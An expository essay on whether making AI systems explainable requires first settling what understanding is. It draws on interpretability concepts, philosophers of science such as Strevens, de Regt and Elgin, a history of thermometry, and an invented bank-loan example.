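# Whether AI systems can be made explainable without settling what understanding is

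## The terms of the question

Interpretability is research into what a trained AI model has learned and how it produces its outputs. It is part of a wider field, explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make AI systems explainable. A system is explainable when information about it can enable a given audience, such as doctors or regulators, to understand the system or its decisions. The field's aim therefore depends on understanding, a term it has no agreed meaning for. Buschmeier (2023) remarks in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that the concept "is rarely the subject of scientific investigation", although the explanations are meant to improve understanding. Can interpretability succeed without an agreed meaning? Can its technical results settle what understanding is, or only make the question more precise?

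Neural networks, the kind of program behind almost every current AI model, show the puzzle behind these questions most clearly. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and compute its output for any input. They can also measure it exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any internal value at any moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this to being a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will, but they write that understanding "remains elusive". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with more than twenty authors (one of whom also works at the AI developer Anthropic), say more bluntly that "we do not understand how they work".

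Part of the reason is that engineers don't write these programs by hand. They choose a training procedure, which gradually adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors on many examples. The resulting program may play Go at a superhuman level, which no one knows how to program by hand, but its method isn't written in any line of the program.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, the neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, a neuron gets 6 − 4 = 2 and passes on 2. With inputs 1 and 4 it gets −2 and passes on 0. In the transformer, the design behind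 assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, one standard block does this for thousands of neurons at once:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is the simple function. The weights stay the same after training. The activations are the numbers the neurons produce, and they change with every input.

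A patient reader could check any of this arithmetic by hand, so we need to specify what researchers don't know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which distinguishes the operations a machine carries out (its implementation), the algorithm those operations add up to, and the goal the computation serves. Researchers know practically everything about a network's implementation, but they mostly don't know its algorithm or its goal.

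Researchers look for patterns across many neurons, rather than asking what each neuron stands for, because many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans. A single neuron's role would be fairly clear if its activation were high whenever a text contained the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if raising it by hand pushed the output towards blue things. The activations of $d$ neurons form a point $h$ in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the point's distance along it is a single number ($\phi^{\top}h$ for a direction $\phi$ of length one).

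A feature is a pattern of this sort, often a direction, that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. Barez and colleagues say that its strength should predict the property's presence and that it should be causally relevant to the model's behaviour involving that property. "Feature" can also mean the property itself, such as a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace much avoidable confusion to this double use. Here "feature" means the pattern inside the model.

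A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a diagram, with nodes for components or features and arrows for the information passed between them. A much-studied example in language models consists of two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Together they continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

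Checking whether such a diagram is right requires intervention, because a number inside a model can track a property without affecting the output. Researchers deliberately change the model's internal state to see what depends on it. They may set a component's activation to zero (ablation), replace it with the activation from a different input (patching), or push the activations along a feature's direction (steering). Even a successful intervention can leave the explanation incomplete. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

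Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. In post hoc explanation, a separate method produces the explanation after training, often in the form of a simpler model that imitates the original. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. If a bank's model turns down a loan, LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The formula might put most of the weight on the applicant's debts. SHAP divides the model's result among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Both methods show the applicant which inputs mattered, but not the steps the model took from those inputs to its decision. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) draws the same contrast but counts mechanistic interpretability as post hoc, since it too examines a finished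 model. That usage is reasonable, but the narrower sense of "post hoc" is more useful when the two approaches need separate names.

The contrast matters for what it means to call an explanation faithful to a model. One pocket calculator might multiply by repeated addition while another looks products up in a stored table. Someone who described the first as a lookup table would get every output right but be wrong about how it works. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions, that description would have behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, but not explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives at each layer to closely match the model's activations over a stated range of inputs.

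### Three kinds of understanding

The first kind of understanding is understanding why something happened. Someone can know that a cup of coffee spilled just by looking at the floor, but understanding why it spilled requires connecting the spill to something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that something happened to understanding why, and reports a view with roots in Aristotle that they gain knowledge of the cause.

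Understanding a subject as a whole is more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) says it would be odd to credit someone with understanding the U.S. Civil War if they could not describe how its different elements depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and understands very little. A person with a complete printout of a network's weights is in much the same position, because every item on the printout is true but it does not show how the items are connected.

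The third kind is practical understanding, which is understanding how to work with something. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) gives the example of a fretsaw, a small saw for cutting curves. A novice may know how to use one and still catch the blade and bang the frame against the wood. A skilled worker has a grasp that carries over to new situations. Bengson argues that practical and theoretical understanding share an underlying nature, though many philosophers treat them as separate phenomena.

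All three apply to AI models. A rejected applicant wants to understand why the model turned down this loan, a scientist may want to understand the model as a whole, and an engineer wants to be able to work with it, which includes correcting it. Success at one does not bring the others along. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still be unable to control the corresponding behaviour reliably. In the other direction, plenty of people get good results from a chatbot without knowing what a weight is. (Whether they have practical understanding in Bengson's sense is less clear. A handful of phrasings that happen to work would not be enough, because skill has to extend to unfamiliar cases.)

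None of these is the same as the feeling of having understood. Many people who think they know how the pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets its lift turn out to be wrong when they try to explain it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel worried about bad explanations that satisfy the questioner, and the same worry applies to AI. An applicant may be satisfied with a neat account of the bank's model that has little to do with how the model works. People's reported satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they understand.

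### Whose understanding

So far, "understanding" has meant a person's understanding of a model. Whether the model itself understands anything is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because they use the same word. Barez and colleagues use it in both senses within a few pages, writing that people do not understand how models work and that models can reach high test scores through shortcuts that reflect no "genuine understanding".

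How well people understand an AI system is a separate question from how well the system understands its subject. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, given a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", answered Toronto. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* relays commentators' later explanation that Watson consulted a sophisticated table of statistical associations between words, extracted from a massive stock of text. People understood Watson fairly well, and this gave them reason to doubt that it understood cities. By contrast, one might well credit a program that plays superb Go with understanding the game, even though nobody can say how it arrives at its moves.

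The same evidence can bear on both questions. Two models may give identical answers on a test even though one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut, and examining their internals can reveal which is which. This helps people understand the models. It is evidence about the models' own understanding only if one adds a premise about what understanding requires.

### Three readings of one claim

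Definitions of explanation in this field tend to rely on the notion of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on systems that explain themselves, gives one of the more exact definitions, in which an explanation is a piece of information $I$ that contributes to a representative $R$ of the audience understanding a thing $X$, in a context $C$ and with a goal $\theta$. Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describes explainability as a process that "engenders understanding in a selected group of explainees". It is easy to move from these definitions to the claim that explainability needs clarity about understanding. That claim can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength.

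On the strongest reading, explainability needs a full theory of understanding, because without one nobody could tell whether an explanation had produced understanding or only the feeling of it. Williams and colleagues make a weaker claim. They argue that researchers need philosophy to clarify what a good mechanistic explanation is, what fixes the content of a feature, and whether a model can have the states that lying requires. But they ask for philosophy as "an ongoing partner", which leaves researchers free to work in the meantime. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) departs further from the strongest reading. It approaches networks through language games, Wittgenstein's name for the practices in which words have their use. It rejects as nonsensical the search for rules that would let people understand a network's use of words, and treats interpretation as makeshift but useful.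 If the same holds for the word "understand", a full theory of understanding is not worth waiting for.

A more modest reading requires only a standard of understanding, meaning a stated test for whether someone understands something. People use such tests all the time without a theory behind them; a driving examiner, for example, passes and fails learners without defining skill. The definition in *In Terms of Explainability* suits this reading because its variables can be specified for each case. Let $R$ be a radiologist, $X$ the reason why a model flagged a scan, $C$ a busy clinic and $\theta$ the decision whether to overrule the model. The test could then be whether radiologists who receive the explanation overrule the model in the right cases. The weak point of this reading is the choice of test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient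 for deep scientific understanding. If so, a test of prediction alone will pass some people who lack that understanding. Buschmeier separates comprehension from "enabledness", roughly the ability to act on what one has understood, and a person could pass a test of one but fail a test of the other.

On the third reading, explainability needs neither a theory nor a standard of understanding in advance, and research clarifies what understanding is as a by-product. Biologists studied cells without first settling the definition of life. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of this belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture about the algorithms that let networks handle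 new cases. Researchers could pursue the conjecture and learn from their successes what it means to understand a network. This reading probably appeals most to working scientists, but it is easy to overrate because "human-understandable" is part of the conjecture, and somebody has to judge whether a given description qualifies.

Different evidence would count against each reading. A single clear case of people coming to understand a model while the theory of understanding remained unsettled would be enough to reject the demand for a full theory. The demand for a standard is harder to defend if reasonable standards lead to opposite verdicts on the same explanation and only a theory could settle which is right. The hope for a by-product seems unfounded if years of results don't change how anyone uses the word "understanding".

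Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, so this report distinguishes two ways a technical result can contribute. A result answers a question about understanding if it supports the same answer under every serious account of understanding. It sharpens the question if it shows exactly where those accounts differ. This distinction is a working tool for this report, not an established one in the literature, and its precision depends on how precisely "serious" is defined.

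Suppose that a model gets top marks in a law exam, and researchers then find that it reproduced the answers word for word from its training data, which contained the exam. Such contamination is a known problem with AI benchmarks. The finding shows, on any serious account of understanding, that the marks are not evidence that the model understands law. Watson's table of word associations is a harder case. Someone who thinks that understanding a word consists in using it correctly over a wide range of questions will give Watson partial credit, counting Toronto among its failures, while someone who thinks that understanding requires a connection to the thing the word names will give it none. Learning about the table need not change either person's mind, but it lets them say precisely what they disagree about.

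## The argument that explaining AI requires an account of understanding

Here is the argument for dependence, in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is explainable only if information about it lets some audience understand the system or its decisions.
2. To tell whether an audience has understood, one needs a standard of understanding.
3. The available standards give different verdicts in cases that matter.
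4. Choosing between conflicting standards takes a view of what understanding is.
5. So making AI explainable takes a view of what understanding is.

The word "view" could mean a complete theory or just a reason for preferring one test to another, and people who accept parts of this argument differ over how much of a theory they want.

The opening premise is close to a definition, and the philosopher Will Fleisher turned it into one in 2022. On his account, a model is interpretable for a stakeholder (a developer, say, or someone the model's decision affects) if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. He defines "transparent" the same way. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with a method whose output puts the stakeholder in a position to understand why the system made its decision. These definitions let him describe three different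 obstacles as cases in which somebody is unable to understand the model. A company may keep its model secret, a patient may lack the training to follow a technical description, and a network may be too complex even for the engineers who built it.

Fleisher is one of the clearest proponents of defining explainability through understanding. He needs some account of understanding to apply these definitions, but he doesn't use a full theory. A person understands why something is so, he says, if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes and can use that information. He offers this only as a sufficient condition, which leaves room for other ways of understanding, but it is enough for his defense of simplified explanations such as LIME's.

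Páez (2019) puts the dependence more strongly in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that unless researchers already grasp what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision, their methods "will lack a well-defined theoretical and practical goal". Part of his case is that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will not acquire a computer scientist's expertise, so an explanation that satisfies its inventor may not help them.

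Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reach a similar position in a review of the philosophical literature. They point out that calling a system interpretable if humans can understand its operations does not help much unless it is clear what understanding is. They would treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and define it in terms of understanding. But they expect that different questions about a model may need different kinds of explanation, and they think the work is worthwhile even if it does not produce a unified picture.

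The field's own researchers have put the problem on their agenda. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by 19 authors, list the search for a useful account of understanding among 27 open problems. They describe three approaches in philosophy, which differ over whether false information can provide understanding, and report no consensus on which of them suits AI. This is good evidence that the disagreement exists. It is weaker evidence that explainability has to wait for its resolution, because the manifesto also proposes ways to make progress on the other 26 problems. (Páez is one of the 19, so the manifesto is not a fully independent voice either.)

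### Explanation without understanding

The oldest objection is that explanation comes first and understanding is a side effect. Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument in which the event to be explained follows from a law and some facts. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. The law is that magnets attract metals containing iron, the fact is that a magnet is nearby, and the movement follows. Who reads this argument affects whether it is understood, but not whether it is sound. Hempel concluded that understanding was a psychological by-product of explanation and did not belong in a philosophical theory of it. Wesley Salmon thought explanations should describe causal processes instead, but he also treated understanding as secondary.

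If they are right, AI researchers should work out what a correct explanation of a model is and leave it to psychologists to find out who understands it. This would support the hope that clarity about understanding will come as a by-product of research, but researchers would still need to clarify the concept of explanation at the outset. Salmon later recalled his frustration with philosophers who gave a couple of examples of explanation, assumed that these made the concept clear enough, and went straight to analysing it. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, quote his warning that an exact analysis which skips the preliminary clarification "is apt to be wide of the mark".

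The philosopher Kareem Khalifa has a more ambitious version. He holds that a theory of how people know scientific explanations can capture everything of philosophical interest about scientific understanding. On this view, understanding an AI model would consist of finding an adequate explanation of it and knowing that explanation. The thesis is still an account of understanding, and a contested one, so anyone who judges explanations of AI by it has accepted the argument's conclusion that explaining AI requires such an account.

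Páez replies that the reduction carries over to AI only if explanations of AI models are the same sort of thing as scientific explanations, and he denies that they are. Scientific explanations have to be true, and he thinks we can't get true explanations of opaque models because nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. One of his reasons is that training involves randomness, but anyone with a copy of the finished network can still recompute its steps. His argument has also become less convincing since he wrote it, because researchers have traced some behaviours to particular components, such as the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. It is therefore too strong to call such tracing impossible, though his point still has practical force because most of what large models do remains untraced.

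Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue against tying explanation to understanding, and say that neural networks are "in one sense, already explainable". Their example is a medical system with an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in a clinic. A Hempel-style explanation of one of its classifications lists the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the system picks the most probable category. The classification follows from these premises by deduction. Extra premises make a deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues make parallel arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations, and conclude that complexity can prevent understanding but not explanation.

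On this view, people lack interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, $h(x) = |x|$. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace this with $f(x) = x$, which is simpler and gives the same outputs over that range. LIME similarly provides a simpler formula around a single input, though that formula is usually only approximate.

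Beisbart and Räz find the distinction "rather stipulative". If explainability were this easy to achieve, they argue, computer scientists would not be striving for it. Those scientists usually want to understand a model, not to have someone interpret an explanation they already have. Páez (2024), in *Axe the X in XAI*, also rejects the claim that the traditional accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to natural phenomena, and prefers to call the goal "understandable AI".

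Erasmus and colleagues can keep their use of the word "explainable" without much harm to the argument that explaining AI requires an account of understanding. In their sense, a hospital that gave its radiologists the network's millions of weights would have explained every classification, but no radiologist would think the hospital had done what they asked. The demand for understanding falls under "interpretable" instead, and it is weaker there. "Easier to understand" is a comparison, so it requires a way to rank two explanations, not a line between understanding and its absence.

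Other definitions weaken the link in different ways. In *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. An account can meet that definition without making the outcome understandable to its reader, and checking whether it does takes a separate evaluation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) calls a model explainable if there is an accurate representation of it, in a language the audience understands, that meets the purpose of the explanation. Checking that a loan officer understands the language of a report is much easier than checking that she understands the model.

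None of this shows that explaining AI requires a full theory of understanding. The by-product reading works reasonably well when the goal is a correct scientific description for no particular reader, but it works badly for a rejected loan applicant, who has a claim to an explanation she can follow. Someone has to check whether the explanation worked for her, and they need a standard to do so.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

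Standards of understanding can be practical rather than philosophical. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends writing down, for each project, who should understand what, how deeply, with what help, and what would count as evidence that they do. For an engineer debugging a system, the evidence might be that she can locate a fault and justify a repair using logs and tests. *In Terms of Explainability* adopts the condition that a person understands something if and only if they have one or more "understanding-related abilities". This condition is circular as a definition, but it becomes usable once someone lists the abilities.

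People who built early thermometers had the same problem of how to trust a test without knowing what it is a test of. Hasok Chang tells their story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU teaching materials on the book outline the main steps. The first standard was bodily sensation, which is useful but unreliable. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Next came thermoscopes, which showed that one thing was hotter than another but gave no numbers. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with sensation, and then used them to overrule sensation in cases like the lukewarm water.

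A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. Slides from NYU list some early candidates, including the first night frost, the greatest summer heat and the freezing of distilled water, which Robert Hooke used in 1663. Some of these were poor choices, since some summers are hotter than others. But nobody could check a candidate with a reliable thermometer, because making one required fixed points. Chang calls the solution epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position.

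All this happened while physicists disagreed about what temperature was, and they still disagreed well over a century after Hooke's fixed point. According to NYU slides on a later chapter, Rumford identified temperature with the frequency of molecular vibrations in 1804, Herapath with the velocity of molecules in 1820, and Waterston with their mass times the square of their velocity in 1843.

So a standard can be good enough to use, and even to improve, before there is an agreed theory of what it measures. This seriously weakens the demand for a full theory. It also gives some support to the by-product reading, since measurement helped refine the concept of temperature. That support is qualified, because thermometry began with a standard, even if it was only how hot something felt to the touch.

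There are plausible candidates for something like fixed points on a scale of understanding. At the bottom is a person who has a printout of a network's weights and no tools for analysing it. Erasmus and colleagues count that printout as part of an explanation, but even they agree that most users would not understand it. Near the top is a person who can look at a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions and say what it will decide for any applicant and which answer would have changed the decision. Beisbart and Räz accept that humans can understand small trees.

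Fleisher lists some general points that theorists also agree on, including that understanding comes in degrees and is possible despite some inaccuracy. The point about inaccuracy looks less settled than he suggests, because Longo and colleagues describe a traditional view on which only true explanations provide understanding.

Fixed points at the extremes do not settle the cases between them. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometers filled with different liquids, on a scale with melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 80. According to NYU's slides, when the calculated temperature was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the olive oil one 37.8, the spirit one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Thermometers that agree at both ends of a scale can therefore disagree badly in the middle. Most AI models that people want explained also lie between two extremes, the three-question tree and the bare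 printout. De Luc favoured mercury, but his calculation assumed that each five-degree rise in a given amount of water takes the same amount of heat, which was itself open to question.

Another difference, which probably matters more, is that all temperatures can be placed on a single scale, while understanding why a model made one decision, understanding the model as a whole and knowing how to work with it cannot. If one engineer can repair a model but not explain it, and a colleague can explain it but not repair it, it is not obvious which of them understands it better. The analogy with thermometers therefore supports separate standards for separate kinds of understanding, each with its own audience and fixed points, much more than it supports one scale for all of them.

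### When the standards disagree

At least in theory, the same description of a model can meet one standard of understanding and fail another. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a faithful description of a reliable scientific model, one that identifies what the model uses and how this reliably tracks its target. This is enough for a weak form of objectual understanding (the philosophers' term for understanding a subject as a whole), which allows connections that are only probabilistic. It falls short of explanatory understanding on stricter readings, which require an account of how something actually comes about.

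A practical person may answer that this rarely makes a difference. The creators of LIME used it on a classifier that told wolves from huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, explain why, and suggest new training pictures to fix it, so they would pass tests of prediction, explanation and control alike. Longo and colleagues add that for most users, in many cases, it may be enough to know how a system's outputs vary with its inputs.

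But the difference can matter. Suppose that a simple formula matches a bank's model on every application similar to a rejected one, and that the applicant's debts are the deciding factor in the formula. The model itself uses the debts to estimate the applicant's age and turns her down because of that estimate. The formula is good advice for the applicant, who wants to know what to change, because she would have got the loan with lower debts. But it would badly mislead a regulator looking for age discrimination. Fleisher makes the related point that the bank owes the applicant the true reason for her treatment, not just one that fits the outcome.

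This case supports the premise that standards disagree where it matters, but it makes trouble for the next step, that choosing between them takes a view of what understanding is. The applicant needs a test of whether she can act on the explanation, and the regulator needs a test of whether it gets the model's actual steps right. Two philosophers with opposite theories of understanding could agree on both choices, because the purposes settle them. (Maya Krishnan goes further and argues that researchers should pursue such purposes directly, without reference to interpretability.)

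Researchers can also choose between tests of understanding without a theory of understanding, much as the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers in the 1840s without deciding what heat was. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not always agree, while air thermometers did better. Similarly, if people who predict a model's behaviour well on one set of new cases do badly on another set of the same difficulty, the test is a poor one under any theory of understanding. This method eliminates bad tests, but two tests can each be consistent and still conflict because they measure different things.

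*Understanding-First AI Engineering* allows that a scientific community may seek understanding for its own sake. Suppose a researcher with that aim can predict what a model will do and steer it reliably, but still wonders whether she understands it. She has no further purpose that could set the standard for her. If she decides that prediction and control are enough, or that they are not, she has taken a view of what understanding is, so the argument succeeds in this case. Even so, she may not need a complete theory. A partial account like Fleisher's would answer her question if she meets its condition and leave it open if she doesn't.

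## What rival accounts of understanding demand of an explanation

Fleisher's condition is one of several accounts of understanding, which are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. In the case used here, the bank and all the numbers are invented. The bank uses a network to decide on loans, and its application form asks for yearly income, total debts, savings, and whether the applicant owns a home. In training, the network learned to approve applicants whose debts are at most half their income and who have at least €5,000 in savings, and to reject everyone else. Home ownership has no effect on its output. Nobody at the bank knows this, because the method is encoded in thousands of weights.

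An analyst fits a simpler model to 100 past decisions and ends up with three rules:

1. Reject applicants whose debts exceed half their income.
2. Of the others, approve homeowners.
3. Reject tenants.

Home ownership gets into the rules because people who own a home usually have savings as well. The 100 applicants fall into five groups:

| Applicants | Number | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
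| Debts above half of income | 40 | reject | reject |
| Lower debts, homeowner, €5,000 or more saved | 36 | approve | approve |
| Lower debts, homeowner, less saved | 2 | reject | approve |
| Lower debts, tenant, €5,000 or more saved | 3 | approve | reject |
| Lower debts, tenant, less saved | 19 | reject | reject |

The rules match the network in 40 + 36 + 19 = 95 cases. Two of the applicants, Ana and Ben, each earn €30,000. Ana owes €20,000, has €8,000 saved and owns her home. Ben owes €10,000, has €1,000 saved and rents. The network and the rules reject them both. A loan officer who relies on the rules will correctly tell Ana that her debts are too high. But the officer will wrongly tell Ben that he was rejected because he rents, when the network would have rejected him even if he owned his home.

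### Grasping a correct explanation

Kelp sorts philosophers of understanding into explanationists, who think understanding essentially involves knowing correct explanations, and manipulationists, who think it involves a special kind of ability. Michael Strevens is an explanationist. On what he calls the simple view, a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. The view is factive, meaning that what the person grasps must be true, at least in its central parts.

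Grasping an explanation takes more than repeating it. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, about a student who can answer that more CO2 in the atmosphere causes global warming but has no idea how it does so. A loan officer who reads "debts too high" off a screen may be in the same position. Strevens has suggested that to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognise instances of it. By that test, the officer grasps Ana's explanation if she can pick out other applicants whose debts are too high for their income.

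Ben's case doesn't count as understanding on the simple view, however well the officer grasps the explanation, because the explanation is incorrect. Strevens's account also shows why she might not notice. He treats understanding a theory separately, as the ability to construct (or at least grasp) potential explanations of other things from it. The officer understands the three rules very well in this sense and can derive Ben's rejection from them in a second, but the rules only imitate the network that Ben asked about.

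Kareem Khalifa, who identifies understanding with knowledge of an explanation, is stricter about Ana's case. On his account, understanding requires only the reliable abilities that go into knowing a correct explanation, so the officer's belief about Ana must be reliable enough to be knowledge. The rules and the network agree on 59 rejections. The rules give a reason that is at least part of the truth for 40 of these applicants and the wrong reason for the other 19. If the officer believes whatever reason the rules give, her method works about two times in three, and she was right about Ana by luck. If her method is to trust the debt rule, it works every time. Khalifa's account needs a way to choose between these descriptions of her method, and the example doesn't supply one.

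Khalifa can also give the three rules partial credit. He has argued that other routes to understanding should be judged by how closely they reproduce what knowing a good and correct explanation would provide, and the rules reproduce some of this because they describe the role of debt correctly.

### Having the right abilities

Alison Hills describes understanding why as a kind of control. If $q$ is the reason $p$ is true, someone who understands why $p$ is true can explain $p$ by citing $q$, do the same in similar cases, and infer $p$ from $q$. The officer can do all this in Ana's case. If another applicant with the same income owes €16,000, the officer can work out that the network will reject him and say why.

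The officer in Ben's case is just as fluent about tenants, but Hills's account doesn't help there, because it requires a correct belief about the reason as well as these abilities. The officer reasons skilfully about a relationship that does not exist in the network. So an account can centre on abilities and still be factive.

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whom Páez also discusses, emphasize what-if questions. On their account, to understand something is to be able to tell what would have happened if things had been different. This ability can be scored by asking, for each of the 100 applicants, whether the network's decision would change if only the entry for home ownership changed. The right answer is always no. The rules give that answer for the 40 applicants with high debts and the opposite answer for the other 60, so they score 40 out of 100. They do much better on a question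 about debt. When the question is whether the decisions for those 60 applicants would change if their debts rose above half their income, the rules are right for 55.

Páez doubts that a what-if account can require truth, since nobody can verify many of the what-ifs that scientists care about. That worry is fair for climate or evolution but much weaker for a network, because anyone with access can change the entry and run the program again. Rerunning the program does not test what would happen in Ben's life, however. If he bought a home, the deposit would probably come out of his savings, and many methods that generate what-if explanations ignore such connections between inputs.

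De Regt himself does not make truth a condition of understanding. Páez reports that he instead requires inferences from a theory to be consistent and to fit the evidence. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, a podcast page that summarises his account, understanding something in science requires the ability to produce a theory-based explanation of it and the skill to work with the theory, for instance by making qualitative predictions without calculating. A theory that scientists can use in this way is intelligible to them, and what counts as intelligible changes over time. In the seventeenth century, the model of an intelligible theory was mechanics in which bodies act by contact. After Newton's success, the model became action at a distance.

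Three rules may barely count as a theory, but they are extremely intelligible. The officer can see without arithmetic that a tenant with modest debts will fail. The rules do well on past applications, but they would fail badly as soon as somebody experimented with the entry for home ownership. On de Regt's account, the officer therefore seems to understand Ben's rejection until someone runs that experiment. His defenders can rightly say that physicists were in the same position with Newton's mechanics, but physicists could not have settled the matter in an afternoon, as someone testing these rules could.

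Philosophers who identify understanding by what people can do may still disagree about whether it requires a true explanation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places de Regt and J. D. Trout, who both take this approach, at opposite ends of a spectrum. Trout takes understanding to be an objective property of the person and thinks that only a true explanation produces it, whereas de Regt thinks the standard depends on the context.

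Timo Speith and colleagues proposed an abilities account of understanding for explainable AI in 2024. They wanted a notion that several disciplines could accept, that researchers could measure, and that would connect explanations to goals such as fairness. They weren't trying to say what understanding ultimately is. They group the relevant abilities into recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing, ordered roughly from less to more demanding.

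For the loan rules this gives a whole profile of verdicts:

- Recognising that an output means "rejected" takes no help from the rules.
- Predicting goes well, at 95 out of 100, and Speith and colleagues accept that prediction need not involve any causal knowledge.
- Assessing gives a mixed result. An auditor who reads the rules would suspect that tenants do worse, and she would be right: among applicants with acceptable debts, the network approves 3 of 22 tenants and 36 of 38 homeowners. She would be wrong about the reason.
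- Intervening and explaining work for Ana and fail for Ben.
- Designing is out of reach, since someone who built a new system from the rules would build a different system.

Which kind of intervention matters depends on the goal. An applicant who wants the loan next time has to be able to change her application, while a developer who wants to repair the network has to change the network.

An obvious objection is that people can show the outward abilities without understanding, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining, and that testers can catch it by asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict counterfactual cases. Only the counterfactual test would catch the loan officer. She can put "he rents" into her own words, but asking her to predict the outcome if Ben owned his home would expose her mistake.

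*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) argues that practical understanding consists of skills, which are more than abilities. A skill is tied to a task, and people learn it and have some control over using it. Anyone with normal eyesight can see an X-ray, but a radiologist has to learn to find tumours in it. An officer who reads decisions off a card with three rules has the ability to predict the network but hardly any skill.

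Stuart also ranks skills by how well they hold up when the surroundings change, and by this measure the rules are fragile. Suppose a new branch gets 100 applicants, 40 of them with high debts as before. Of the other 60, half own their home, and half of the owners and half of the non-owners have enough savings. The rules now match the network for only 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 applicants. Stuart's criterion is a useful addition because a test on one set of applicants would never reveal this fragility.

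Stuart's account fits explanations less well in another respect, because he thinks understanding should be a praiseworthy achievement, usually one that took effort, and a good explanation is supposed to save effort. He allows for a "deviant" kind of understanding that comes too easily to deserve praise, and that kind would be enough for a rejected applicant.

### Understanding through useful falsehoods

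Many scientific explanations are false in some respects and still seem to help. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. Catherine Elgin remarks that there are no such molecules, yet a student who learns the law surely understands something about gases. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that understanding does not require strict truth, and that a representation can be good enough for a purpose despite its falsehoods. On this view, understanding consists largely in knowing how to use the information the representation provides.

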